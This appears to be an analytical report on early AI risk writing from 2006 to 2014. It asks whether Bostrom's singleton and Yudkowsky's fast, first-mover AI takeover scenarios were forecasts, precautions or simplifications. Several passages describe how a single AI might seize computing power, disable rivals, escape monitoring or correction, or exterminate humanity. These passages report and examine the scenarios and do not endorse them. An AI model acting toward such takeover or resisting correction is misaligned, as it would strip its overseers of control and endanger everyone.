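# The Single Dominant AI in Early AI Risk Writing, 2006 to 2014: Prediction or Working Assumption?

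## The terms, and how to tell a forecast from a working assumption

Early writing on AI risk often describes a future in which one agent controls the world. That agent may be a government or an alliance of states, but this report is mainly concerned with a single AI system that improves its own abilities so quickly that no rival can keep up. Several authors discussed this scenario at length between 2006 and 2014. It is not always clear whether they expected it, planned for it as a precaution, or chose it because one powerful agent is easier to think about than many.

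Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the general concept in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note published in a journal in 2006, and returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), drafted a chapter in 2006 that appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He later wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The economist Robin Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's view in their 2008 blog debate.

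### The terms

A *singleton*, in Bostrom's definition, is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a machine or even a shared moral code would qualify, so a singleton need not involve AI. The *singleton hypothesis* is his claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one. A *lone dominant agent* is the narrower case in which the singleton is one AI system, or one project together with its AI, that has surpassed all rivals. In a *multipolar outcome*, several agents of comparable power remain.

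Bostrom's 2014 book defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on the book, distinguishes this from a singleton. An agent could hold such an advantage and decline to use it, and a singleton could form without one, for instance if states slowly agreed to pool their powers. Grace also cautions that the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control them.

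*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom calls it fast when it takes days or less, and participants in the 2008 debate used "foom" and "hard takeoff" to mean much the same thing. Earlier usage was looser. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length study of how to build a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) described a hard takeoff as lasting weeks or hours and a slow one as lasting months or years.

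A takeoff is *local* when it happens inside one system or project while the rest of the world does not keep pace. If every laboratory's systems improved a thousandfold in the same week, the takeoff would be fast but not local, because no laboratory would gain a lead. Speed still affects who wins, since a project six months behind the leader has time to catch up if the takeoff lasts twenty years but not if it lasts one week.

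### Four uses of a scenario

A *forecast* is a claim that something will happen, or that it has a stated chance of happening. One dry day does not refute a meteorologist who gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, but a critic can test her forecasts over many such days, because it should rain on about seven in ten of them. No such test exists for a claim about who ends up controlling the world, because it concerns one event, often without a date. A critic has to examine the supporting claims instead, such as how fast AI would improve or how far the leading project would pull ahead.

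A *conservative assumption* is a premise that a planner adopts, even if it is unlikely to be true, because wrongly rejecting it would do more harm than wrongly accepting it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a toll bridge. Someone estimating the toll income should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks, because overbuilding wastes money while underbuilding can kill people. A conservative estimate can therefore be higher or lower than the expected value, depending on which error would be worse.

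The engineer's reasoning also works only if the heavy case is harder in every respect that matters, so that a bridge fit for trucks is fit for cars. Yudkowsky relies on this when he says that a minivan can drive over a bridge built for tanks. He argues that an AI that stays friendly when it has advanced nanotechnology would probably stay friendly when it runs the traffic lights. He admits that a designer can make so many conservative assumptions that the problem has no solution, and he recommends overdesign especially where it takes little extra effort. Preparing for the extreme case can leave people worse prepared for what happens if the extra strength takes a lot of effort, or if the extreme case is different from the ordinary one rather than a harder version of it.

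An *idealization* is a deliberate simplification that its user knows to be false in detail. Physicists study a block sliding down a frictionless plane, although no such plane exists, because the problem then has a clean answer. Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) is a standard philosophical treatment of the method. Bakshi's *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (2022) quotes McMullin's description of it as the "deliberate simplifying of something complicated" to reach at least a partial understanding. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) similarly defines idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into a theory, but reports little agreement among philosophers on what justifies the practice.

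There may be no single justification for idealization. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, distinguish three types and justify each differently. Galilean idealization makes a problem tractable, with the understanding that later work can restore what it left out. Minimalist idealization keeps only the causes that matter most. Multiple-models idealization uses several models of one phenomenon, each of which distorts something different.

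A falling body shows how a Galilean idealization works when it works well. In an example that Bakshi takes from the philosopher John Norton, a body of unit mass falls from rest through a medium with a small friction coefficient μ. Its speed v obeys

dv/dt = g − μv, which gives v = (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. Expanding this in powers of μ gives v = gt − gμt²/2 + …, and if μ is zero, as in a vacuum, only v = gt remains. For small μt the simple formula is therefore wrong by a fraction of about μt/2. With μ at 0.01 per second, it is off by 1 per cent after two seconds, while after 200 seconds it gives more than twice the true speed. The physicist knows what she left out, can put it back, and can calculate when leaving it out stops being harmless.

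An analyst who assumes away an AI's rivals has no obvious counterpart of μ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* discusses a further difficulty, which concerns limits. Results from an ideal case carry over to a real one if the real system behaves more like the ideal system as its conditions approach the ideal. In some systems this fails, and behaviour at the limit differs from behaviour near it. A world with one powerful AI and no rivals might be such a limit, because one weak rival able to retaliate could change the powerful AI's behaviour by far more than the rival's share of the world's power would suggest.

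It also matters what exactly a simplification is supposed to claim. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, takes an economic model that sets a country's exports and imports to zero, and points out that an economist can mean at least four things by it. Suppose a writer on AI likewise sets the power of all rivals to zero. In Mäki's terms, the writer may be making any of these claims:

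- negligibility: rivals exist, but their influence is too small to matter for the purpose;
- applicability: the analysis covers only worlds in which one agent is far ahead;
- tractability: the problem is too hard with the rivals included;
- early step: a later version of the analysis will bring the rivals in.

The claim that a leading AI's rivals are negligible deserves suspicion because it contains a prediction. It holds only if one AI pulls far ahead, and Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether that would happen. A writer who assumes a single AI to keep the analysis tractable is not making that prediction.

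A *conditional claim* is about what would happen if a scenario occurred. For example, naval officers might play out a blockade of their own ports to learn how long the fuel would last. Whether their answer is right does not depend on how likely a blockade is, and they can play the game without expecting one. Unlike an idealization, a conditional claim does not require a false premise, since the blockade might happen just as the officers imagined it. After a vivid week of war-gaming, however, people can easily remember how likely the fuel is to run out in a blockade and forget how unlikely the blockade is. If a blockade has a 10 per cent chance, and the fuel would run out in 90 per cent of blockades, the chance of a blockade that exhausts the fuel is 9 per cent.

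### One sentence, two jobs

An author can use a scenario in two of these ways in the same sentence. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured an extremely powerful AI emerging from an ultrarapid takeoff, "not just because it's the conservative assumption" or the outcome with the highest stakes, but because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario". He was openly treating the scenario as both a precaution and a forecast. Confusion starts when a critic attacks the forecast and a defender answers with the precaution. Evidence that takeoff will be slow weakens the forecast, but the precaution may still be justified if a fast takeoff remains possible and preparing for it takes few resources.

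Conservative assumptions and idealizations are easier to confuse, because someone who uses either can truthfully say they never predicted the outcome. A conservative assumption should describe the case that is more dangerous to ignore, whereas an idealization should describe a case that is easier to analyse. A single dominant agent could meet both criteria, but each needs a separate argument. Showing that one agent is easier to model than twenty does not show that planning for one agent is safe.

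In 2001, Yudkowsky treated AI's dominance over humanity and the existence of only one AI as separate assumptions. His tables list a drastic power imbalance between AI and humanity as the conservative assumption for anyone designing a friendly AI. They list a single AI as the *non*-conservative assumption and many AIs with diverse goals as the conservative one, because one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. (The word "singleton" in that table means only that there is one AI.) His default scenario nevertheless had a single self-improving AI, and he based this on the dynamics of self-improvement, which is a reason to expect that outcome.

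### Five tests

Because authors seldom label their premises, a reader has to work from other signs. Five questions help.

1. Does the author give odds? Numbers indicate a forecast, and so do phrases such as "more likely true than not", which is Bostrom's verdict on the singleton hypothesis. Design loads and war-games need no odds. Their absence is weaker evidence than their presence, since people often expect things without putting a figure on them.

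2. Does the author argue that the scenario will happen, or only that it could? For "could", a plausible mechanism is enough. For "will", or even "probably will", the author also needs reasons why other outcomes are less likely. The word "default" needs care, because it can mean the likeliest case or merely the case that a writer assumes until someone specifies another.

3. Does the author justify the scenario by the cost of being wrong? A proper justification compares two mistakes: planning for one dominant AI and getting many, and planning for many and getting one. Calling an assumption conservative is not yet a comparison.

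4. Does the author say what survives if the scenario is false? The bridge still stands if the trucks never come, and the navy's fuel estimate remains correct even if it proves useless. As Mäki observes, a scientist drops a hypothesis on finding it false, whereas everyone knows from the start that an idealization is false. What survives in that case depends on whether anyone can check the results against something more realistic. McMullin accepted simplifications for the sake of tractability so long as science could in principle replace them later, according to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. That may ask too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports arguments that scientists cannot remove some distortions without dismantling the whole model, and Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, defend looser ways of checking that stop short of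 full reversal. Even on the looser standard, an author who idealizes owes the reader some account of which conclusions depend on there being only one agent.

5. Does the author analyse the alternatives in earnest? Someone who leaves out rivals to make a first step should bring them back at some point, and someone who leaves them out as a precaution should ask whether a world of many AIs has dangers of its own. The number of pages on multipolar outcomes is a poor guide. A chapter that introduces several competing AIs only to explain why one of them must win belongs to the argument for the forecast.

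## Bostrom's singleton, 1998 to 2006: a broad concept and a mild prediction

Bostrom was discussing singletons eight years before his paper on them appeared. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, describes an open debate on the Extropians email list in September 1998 about the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of a singularity, a sudden transformation of the world by superhuman intelligence. During those weeks Yudkowsky referred to Bostrom's "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, replied that the phrase could mislead. He had defined a singleton as a power with no external competition, limited only by physics and its own standards. It could still allow competition inside its borders, however savage. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form "in the non-distant future".

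In a post of 22 November, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition of a singleton. He wrote that a singleton could have one mind or contain many independent ones, and that the concept had more to do with global efficiency. Hanson had described a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up resources on a cosmic scale. Bostrom considered such a race incompatible with the singleton hypothesis because it would be globally wasteful. The hypothesis did not specify what the singleton would be efficient at. The singleton's goal might be to let humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

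Another member of the list thought "noncoercive world government" was a fair name for this but sounded odd. Bostrom answered that freedom from coercion does not require satisfying everyone's desires. He added that if people lived as uploads (minds running on computers), a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or rob one another.

Bostrom also explained why he was studying the subject. He reported that Yudkowsky thought the world after the singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom thought that several paths might be open and that human choices beforehand might determine which one was taken, so people should learn what the possibilities were. That is a reason to analyse singletons even if they are unlikely.

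### A remedy for runaway evolution

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity could go extinct or lose most of its potential, introduced the singleton as a possible remedy for one such risk, which he describes in an appendix. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve very fast. The activities people value, such as play, might not be the most advantageous. Bostrom calls those who spend resources on such activities "hobbyists", and he expects them to lose out to more single-minded competitors.

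How badly the hobbyists lose depends on how well property rights are enforced. Suppose they and their rivals start equally rich, but the hobbyists' wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and their rivals' by 3 per cent. After a century the hobbyists are seven times richer than before but own only 27 per cent of the total. Even this mild outcome requires nearly perfect enforcement. Without it, the rivals could take what the hobbyists own, and the hobbyists could die out.

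A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a neighbouring society that spent nothing on hobbyists would grow faster and eventually displace it. Bostrom concludes that the only way to avoid this may be to have one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. He calls it an open question whether such an agent will form, and he gives no odds. In his 2006 paper, he refers readers to *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) for a fuller analysis of this kind of danger.

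The 2002 survey also describes several lone dominant agents, but Bostrom discusses them separately and does not call them singletons. One is an upload that takes over if it enhances itself so suddenly that it becomes superhuman while everyone else is still at roughly human level, and if it wants to keep others from following. Another is a small group that controls the first superintelligence and may use it to impose its values on the world if the superintelligence arises suddenly and becomes powerful enough. A third is a superintelligence with badly chosen goals, whose takeover he presents as a possibility without attaching conditions. He writes that these scenarios appear to have substantial probability, but he gives no number for any of them.

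### What the 2006 paper counts as a singleton

Bostrom presents *What is a Singleton?* as a write-up of informal remarks that he published in 2002. The definition no longer mentions efficiency. A singleton now needs the power to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and the power to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Two singletons could exist if they were too far apart to affect each other.

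Bostrom's examples show that the concept has little to do with machines in particular. A self-enforcing moral code, for instance, could become a singleton. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another in trade. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders lose so much business that they join out of self-interest. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate all of world society, Bostrom counts it as a decision-making agency.

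He says the same of a world in which all advanced cultures come to share fundamentally the same values. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, had already considered a version of this as an explanation for the absence of alien colonists. If there were a sound reason not to colonise space indiscriminately, superintelligent machines in every civilisation might discover it, and then either seize power or persuade their governments. Convergence fits the definition of a singleton poorly, because people can share a value and still be in conflict. Two people who each care most about their own survival have the same value in one sense, but they may still fight over the last place in a lifeboat. Bostrom's example requires a stronger kind of agreement, in which the cultures agree on what the world should be like.

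A superintelligent machine could be a singleton and remain almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security. It might encourage diversity among those living under it. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, inefficient and meddlesome like large human bureaucracies.

What unites these cases is the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly on its own and all of them end up worse off. A species with that ability may develop very differently in the long run from one without it, and this is Bostrom's reason for putting a parliament, a machine and a moral code under one heading. He lists four problems that a good singleton could solve:

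- arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war;
- a wasteful race to colonise space;
- extreme inequality, for instance after one state, group or person gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it against everyone else;
- evolution towards a world without the things people value, which a singleton could prevent by changing which traits succeed.

The item about inequality matters most here. Bostrom notes that a person or group that used superintelligent AI to seize the world might well form a singleton. He still lists protection from such a seizure as an advantage of a singleton, because one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. "Singleton" therefore covers both a lone dominant agent and an institution that people might build to stop one.

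The main disadvantage is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. Today a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, lose its people to emigration, suffer invasion or copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it, although a good one could maintain different societies within it as insurance. Bostrom adds the possible costs of bureaucracy and the danger that someone will try to impose a singleton by force on powerful opponents, though trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

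### Why he expected one

In the paper's fifth section, Bostrom calls the singleton hypothesis an open question but says that, in his opinion, it is "more likely true than not". This prediction is weaker than the thesis he stated in September 1998. The singleton no longer has to arrive soon, only eventually, and it need not be permanent, though he thinks surveillance and mind control might make it so.

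The claim is much easier to accept without a deadline. If the chance of a singleton forming is only 5 per cent in any century, the chance that one forms within *n* centuries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which exceeds one half once *n* reaches 14 and keeps rising. Bostrom does not argue this way, and the calculation assumes that a singleton remains possible. Humanity could die out first, or scatter into space colonies that no single authority can control.

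The risk of extinction alone could make the singleton hypothesis much less likely. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. That figure includes disasters that would themselves be singletons, such as a repressive world government, so it is not a probability of extinction. But if there were a 25 per cent chance of extinction before any singleton formed, the hypothesis would be more likely true than false only if a singleton formed in more than two thirds of the remaining futures.

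Bostrom argues from history that people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances and international bodies, and that extrapolating this trend leads to a singleton. The latest steps are weaker evidence than the earlier ones, because multinational companies and international bodies lack the two powers in his definition. The United Nations cannot tax its members as a government taxes citizens, or stop a great power from defying it. Empires have also broken up into smaller states, which is in large part why UN membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193. Many states also united against an outside enemy, which a world state would not have.

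Even if the extrapolation is right, it predicts only some form of global order and gives no reason to expect that the final unit will be a machine. The units in the series are groups of people, which merged through conquest, treaty and trade over thousands of years. Some conquerors owed their success to better weapons or organisation, which is a partial precedent for an AI with a technological lead. But no conqueror has outgrown the rest of the world combined, let alone within days.

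Bostrom's remarks on technology are similarly broad. Surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI might all help a singleton form. A world government could use all of these. Cryptography might hinder a singleton by making central control harder, though less so if the singleton did not depend on central control. Bostrom does not estimate which effect is larger.

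Bostrom also describes a political route, in which support for a singleton could grow gradually if global coordination problems become more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He allows that if a singleton's drawbacks and risks outweighed its benefits, enlightened resistance could make one less likely. This route leads to an institution that people choose and doesn't require any project to pull ahead of the others.

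Only his remarks about a technological lead directly concern a lone dominant agent. A singleton, he writes, is "a plausible outcome" of many scenarios in which one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. The leader could use its superiority to keep others from catching up, above all in technologies essential to its security. He developed this idea in his 2014 book as the decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom does not say how likely such a lead is, how fast AI would improve, or why rivals would fall behind. The agency might also be a state using AI, or might owe its lead to nanotechnology.

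### A forecast of one thing and not the other

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is a forecast, since he gives odds for it and reasons why a singleton will probably form. The forecast is mild, because the odds may be only slightly better than even and he mentions forces working against a singleton. He does not defend the hypothesis as a conservative assumption. The advantages and disadvantages he discusses concern whether a singleton would be good for the world, and he never compares the consequences of wrongly expecting one with those of wrongly ruling one out.

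Much of Bostrom's short paper concerns what goes wrong among many independent powers and what their independence protects, so he is not leaving out rivals to simplify the problem. If the hypothesis is false, that analysis still applies and may become more urgent, because there would be no singleton to solve the coordination problems. His abstract recommends the concept as useful for "formulating and analyzing possible scenarios" and does not mention the hypothesis.

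Bostrom gives no odds that a singleton will form through a lead in AI and says only that it could happen. By the same tests, this is a conditional claim. Every lone dominant agent is a singleton, so a lone dominant agent cannot be more probable than a singleton of any kind, and it can be far less probable. For example, a reader could consistently give the singleton hypothesis 60 per cent, think that a singleton would have a one-in-four chance of being a lone AI system, and so give a lone dominant agent 15 per cent.

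Readers can easily lose this distinction. Yudkowsky had already used "singleton" in 2001 to mean merely that there is one AI. The entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong begins with Bostrom's broad definition, but its first example is an artificial general intelligence after an intelligence explosion, and its second is a world government armed with mind control and surveillance. It omits the democratic republic, the shared values and the moral code. Bostrom's hypothesis and the historical trend behind it appear only after a warning that a singleton may obliterate civilisation on coming to power. None of this is false, but someone who has just read about an all-powerful AI will naturally picture one on reaching the prediction, and may suppose that Bostrom's odds apply to it.

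The narrower prediction, that a single AI will become dominant, would need different evidence. A world federation formed in the year 3000 would confirm the singleton hypothesis even if dozens of comparable AI systems had existed for centuries before it. A single AI can become dominant only if it gets ahead while its rivals are still weak enough to overtake, so its chances depend on how quickly AI improves and how soon other projects can copy the leader's advances. The growth of chiefdoms into states provides little evidence about either.

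## Yudkowsky's papers, 2006 to 2013: a cautious assumption that he also believed

Yudkowsky concentrated on how quickly an AI might improve, a question Bostrom had left open. He wrote the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk" for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). The chapter is about the need for Friendly AI, his term for AI whose goals remain good for humanity however capable it becomes.

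Yudkowsky argues that an AI might improve very fast because it could rewrite its own code, then use the better code to find further improvements. People can learn and practise, but they cannot rebuild their brains, which have changed little in 10,000 years.

His analogy is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. At *k* = 0.9994, one fission would lead to about 1,700 in all before the chain died out. At *k* = 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, the chain would grow indefinitely. The team had added material slowly and steadily, but the reactor's behaviour changed abruptly once *k* passed 1. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could cross a similar threshold when each improvement leads, on average, to slightly more than one further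 improvement.

Growth can be slow even above the threshold. A generation of neutrons in Fermi's pile lasted about a tenth of a second, so 1,200 generations passed in two minutes and the radiation doubled (1.0006¹²⁰⁰ is about 2). If each round of AI improvement took a month, the same *k* would give a doubling time of 96 years. A sudden jump requires a much larger *k* or much shorter rounds. Yudkowsky points out that transistors, like nuclear reactions, are far faster than human neurons.

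He has other reasons to expect a jump. Natural selection enlarged and reorganised the brains of human ancestors gradually over millions of years, yet people went from caves to skyscrapers within a few tens of thousands of years. A promising prototype might also attract another $100 million and run on a thousand times as much computing power. He doubts that this would make it anywhere near a thousand times more intelligent, but he does not trust that doubt without a proper calculation.

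### Three reasons for one assumption

Yudkowsky then asks readers to concede "for the sake of argument" that an AI could make a sudden, large leap in intelligence. In the same sentence he adds that this seems to him "probable in the real world". The claim that follows is therefore conditional on a leap that he considers likely.

Yudkowsky argues that if a leap is possible, people must work out how to make AI friendly before anyone builds a general AI. In that case, programmers cannot rely on monitoring the AI, rewriting it against its will, using military force, or keeping control of a button that rewards it. He thinks nobody should rely on these things anyway.

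He explains that he tends to assume "arbitrarily large potential jumps for intelligence" because:

- this is "the conservative assumption";
- it discourages proposals for "building AI without really understanding it";
- such jumps strike him as "probable-in-the-real-world".

The word "potential" matters, because he allows that a well-designed AI might be able to improve explosively and choose to grow more slowly.

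If large jumps turned out to have only a 5 per cent chance, Yudkowsky's forecast would be wrong, but his argument for caution could still hold, since a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a hostile AI justifies a good deal of preparation. He uses "conservative" in the same sense as the engineer in his toll-bridge example.

Discouraging careless design could still be a reason to assume large jumps even if they were impossible, because it concerns how the assumption affects programmers and is no evidence about what AI will do. A driving instructor may tell pupils to assume a child is hiding behind every parked car, and the habit will make them better drivers even on a street without children. Yudkowsky similarly calls absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption" that exposes broken designs. He thinks an AI's design is already wrong if the AI would hurt people once it had magical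 powers.

A strict assumption can also make designers reject methods that would have worked. Yudkowsky thought the most powerful AI techniques of the time were basically incompatible with Friendly AI as he conceived it. He gave neural networks as an example, because their users cannot see how they reach decisions. If AI improved slowly, people might correct an opaque system's mistakes as they appeared, but someone who assumed large jumps would never try this.

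Conversely, he writes that if he came across a domain where slow improvement was the conservative assumption, he would demand that a plan not fail catastrophically if an AI "lingers at a near-human stage for years or longer". He gives no example of such a domain.

Yudkowsky gives no figure for the chance of a jump and declines to offer "narrow confidence intervals". But he later writes that sharp jumps are "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability", which is a forecast by the first of the five tests.

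### From a fast AI to a first mover

The chapter classifies strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Yudkowsky considers plans that need everyone's cooperation unworkable, because one small group can defeat them. Plans that need a majority, such as a majority of a legislature or of the world's states, sometimes work but take decades. A local plan needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place. He observes that raising $100 million is hard, but vastly easier than bringing about a global political change.

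Whether a plan could work depends on what a single AI can do. A majority plan may be enough if the first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones. Researchers would copy each other's successes, and governments could require them to publish their safety methods or penalise those whose AIs caused damage.

A local plan could be enough if there is what Yudkowsky calls a *first-mover effect*, where the future depends mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence. He needs to assume that an unfriendly AI that passes the threshold first can wipe out humanity, and that a friendly one can stop a hostile AI from arising or from harming people, or find another way to keep humanity safe.

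Yudkowsky imagines three ways this could happen. AI projects might be so sparse that no second AI crosses the threshold before the first can overcome all opposition. The first AI might take over the internet's computing power and keep others from using it. In the third and closest case, one AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival and achieves molecular nanotechnology six hours before it. The winner could then disable the rival's research. Yudkowsky considers it physically possible for a mind to think a million times faster than a human, and such a mind could do nearly 700 years of human thinking in six hours.

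Yudkowsky describes how one AI could win and argues at length that an AI might improve fast, but he gives little reason to expect AI projects to be sparse or a lead of a few hours to be decisive. His precedent is *Homo sapiens*, which ended up with "all the technological marbles" although chimpanzees were close behind. This is weak evidence for a lone dominant agent, because humans compete and fight with one another. AIs could likewise leave humans far behind while remaining one another's rivals.

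Yudkowsky mentions a world of many AIs. He writes that if they were like unusually able people, the result would resemble a conflict between an AI tribe and a human tribe. The AI tribe might exterminate the humans or gain economic control of their future. He spends little time on this because he doubts that AI would reach the level of human genius and then stop.

### How far the caution reaches

Yudkowsky is cautious about first-mover effects as well as speed. After calling sharp jumps likely, he says that a much more serious problem is using strategies meant for slow-growing AIs. These strategies would fail catastrophically if there were a first-mover effect, so his own strategy tends to focus on the case where the first AI must be friendly. He thinks designing for slow growth is tempting because fast jumps are unfamiliar in everyday life and slow growth demands less of the designer.

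Yudkowsky's assumption that a hostile first AI could kill everyone is cautious, but he also makes the hopeful assumption that a friendly first AI could protect everyone from then on. A local plan depends on this second assumption. "We only need to get Friendly AI right in one place and one time", he writes, though it has to be on the first try.

He also describes a worse world, where one AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs, and no AI could stop people from building more. He compares this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs eventually comes up. If each new AI had a 1 per cent chance of being the fatal one, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving the first hundred and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five hundred. With a first-mover effect and the same 1 per cent risk, the chance of survival would be 99 per cent.

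Someone who always planned for the worst would plan for that world. Yudkowsky calls it unlikely, without giving an argument, and says humanity would be doomed in it. It is reasonable not to base a plan on a case where no plan works. But then he chose the single-winner case partly because he believed it was more likely, and partly because he believed people could do something about it. Comparing the harm from two mistaken assumptions would not have been enough to settle the choice.

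Yudkowsky says that if sharp jumps don't occur, people should be able to switch to making a majority of AIs friendly. He expects the technical work done for the extreme case to leave them better off. That is plausible, because twenty laboratories could all use a design that stays friendly even with absolute power. Switching is more difficult politically, because a majority plan, by his own account, begins with building a movement and takes decades. People who wait to see whether a jump occurs may therefore start too late.

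His local plan may also fail the test he proposed for slow improvement. A Friendly AI that stayed near human level for years would be too weak to protect people from the AIs that other projects built in the meantime.

### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky returned to the speed of improvement in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. MIRI described this 93-page report as explaining one of the open problems in its research programme (*“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, 2013). In his announcement, Yudkowsky called it a "hopefully more coherent successor" to his debate with Hanson and hoped that economists would work on the problem. The report is reprinted at the end of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

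The report's main question is what an AI gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky returns to the reactor's *k* and describes three possibilities. If *k* is below 1, the process dies out. For example, an AI that invests work *w* in itself might gain log(*w*), and then log(*w* + log(*w*)) once it reinvests that gain. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first result is 6.908 and every later one is about 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

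If *k* is slightly above 1, AIs gradually speed up an economy in which each AI contributes only a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is far above 1 and each round is short, the first AI to sustain its own improvement becomes vastly more intelligent in a relatively short time.

Yudkowsky believes that the returns are "probably large". He sees no sign in the fossil record that each successive improvement in the brains of human ancestors took ten times as long as the one before. Natural selection drove those improvements from outside at a fairly steady rate, whereas an AI that got better at research would speed up its own next improvement. He also takes psychological research on human error to suggest that human thinking is far below what is possible. He therefore expects a self-improving AI either to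 get stuck without outside help or to break through, with few cases in between.

How long the breakthrough would take is much less clear. Yudkowsky writes that the period before superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". That range leaves open whether a rival would have time to catch up. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and proposes that each side write down its growth curves and say which ones past observations would rule out.

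Yudkowsky held to the forecast after these papers and was still arguing for sudden jumps in an exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). A commenter adds, in *Eliezer strongly believes that discrete jumps will happen*, that the crux for Yudkowsky is how capable AI becomes and how fast, rather than whether its progress is discontinuous.

The 2013 report also makes a deliberate simplification. Yudkowsky suggests first working out how fast an AI could improve if it tried as hard as it could and nobody set out to stop it. He reasons that there is little point in slowing an AI down unless it would otherwise improve quickly. This simplification is sensible for measuring returns on reinvestment, but it leaves out interference, one of the main things a rival might do.

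Hanson made a similar point when Yudkowsky complained that one of Hanson's growth models left out important factors. Hanson replied that excluding them did not mean he thought they were negligible, and that models usually can't be built without such omissions. Yudkowsky agreed in general, but thought these omissions had biased the result in a predictable direction. The same objection applies to a model that leaves out an AI's rivals, since it will tend to exaggerate how easily the AI gets its way.

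Yudkowsky devotes a section to whether an intelligence explosion would be local or involve the whole economy, and how the size of the returns affects the answer. He allows that a global population of AIs could also pass the threshold together, so large returns alone don't settle the question. Suppose that two equally good projects start a week apart and neither can copy the other. If their AIs double in ability every week, the leader is always twice as capable as its rival. If they double every day, it is 128 times as capable. Faster growth widens the lead that a given head start produces, but it doesn't create the head start or prevent copying.

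Yudkowsky warns that his three possibilities combine several things that might vary independently. But when he summarises his thesis, he infers a single winner directly from speed. If an AI can grow quickly by human standards, he writes, the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI "can end up mostly determining the final outcomes" for life from Earth. That outcome also requires the first such AI to stay ahead of the second.

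### An explosion without a winner

Other writers of the period made their arguments without assuming a single dominant AI. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion in "The Singularity" (2010) and replied to critics in 2012. Yudkowsky quotes the reply, in which Chalmers says the key issue is a "proportionality thesis": within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. This thesis could hold whether there is one such system or many competing ones.

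In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Muehlhauser (2012), then the director of Yudkowsky's institute, and Anna Salamon argue that an intelligence explosion is plausible. Answering an objection from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, they write that an explosion in their sense, and in Chalmers's, requires merely that a program "self-improve to vastly outperform humans". Because this definition compares the program with humans and not with other programs, a hundred laboratories each building one in the same year would count as an intelligence explosion, whether or not any of the hundred could dominate the rest.

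## The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson: would one system pull ahead?

Hanson expected very fast growth spread over many competitors, much like the hundred laboratories. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. The 2013 volume collects the posts and some of the comments.

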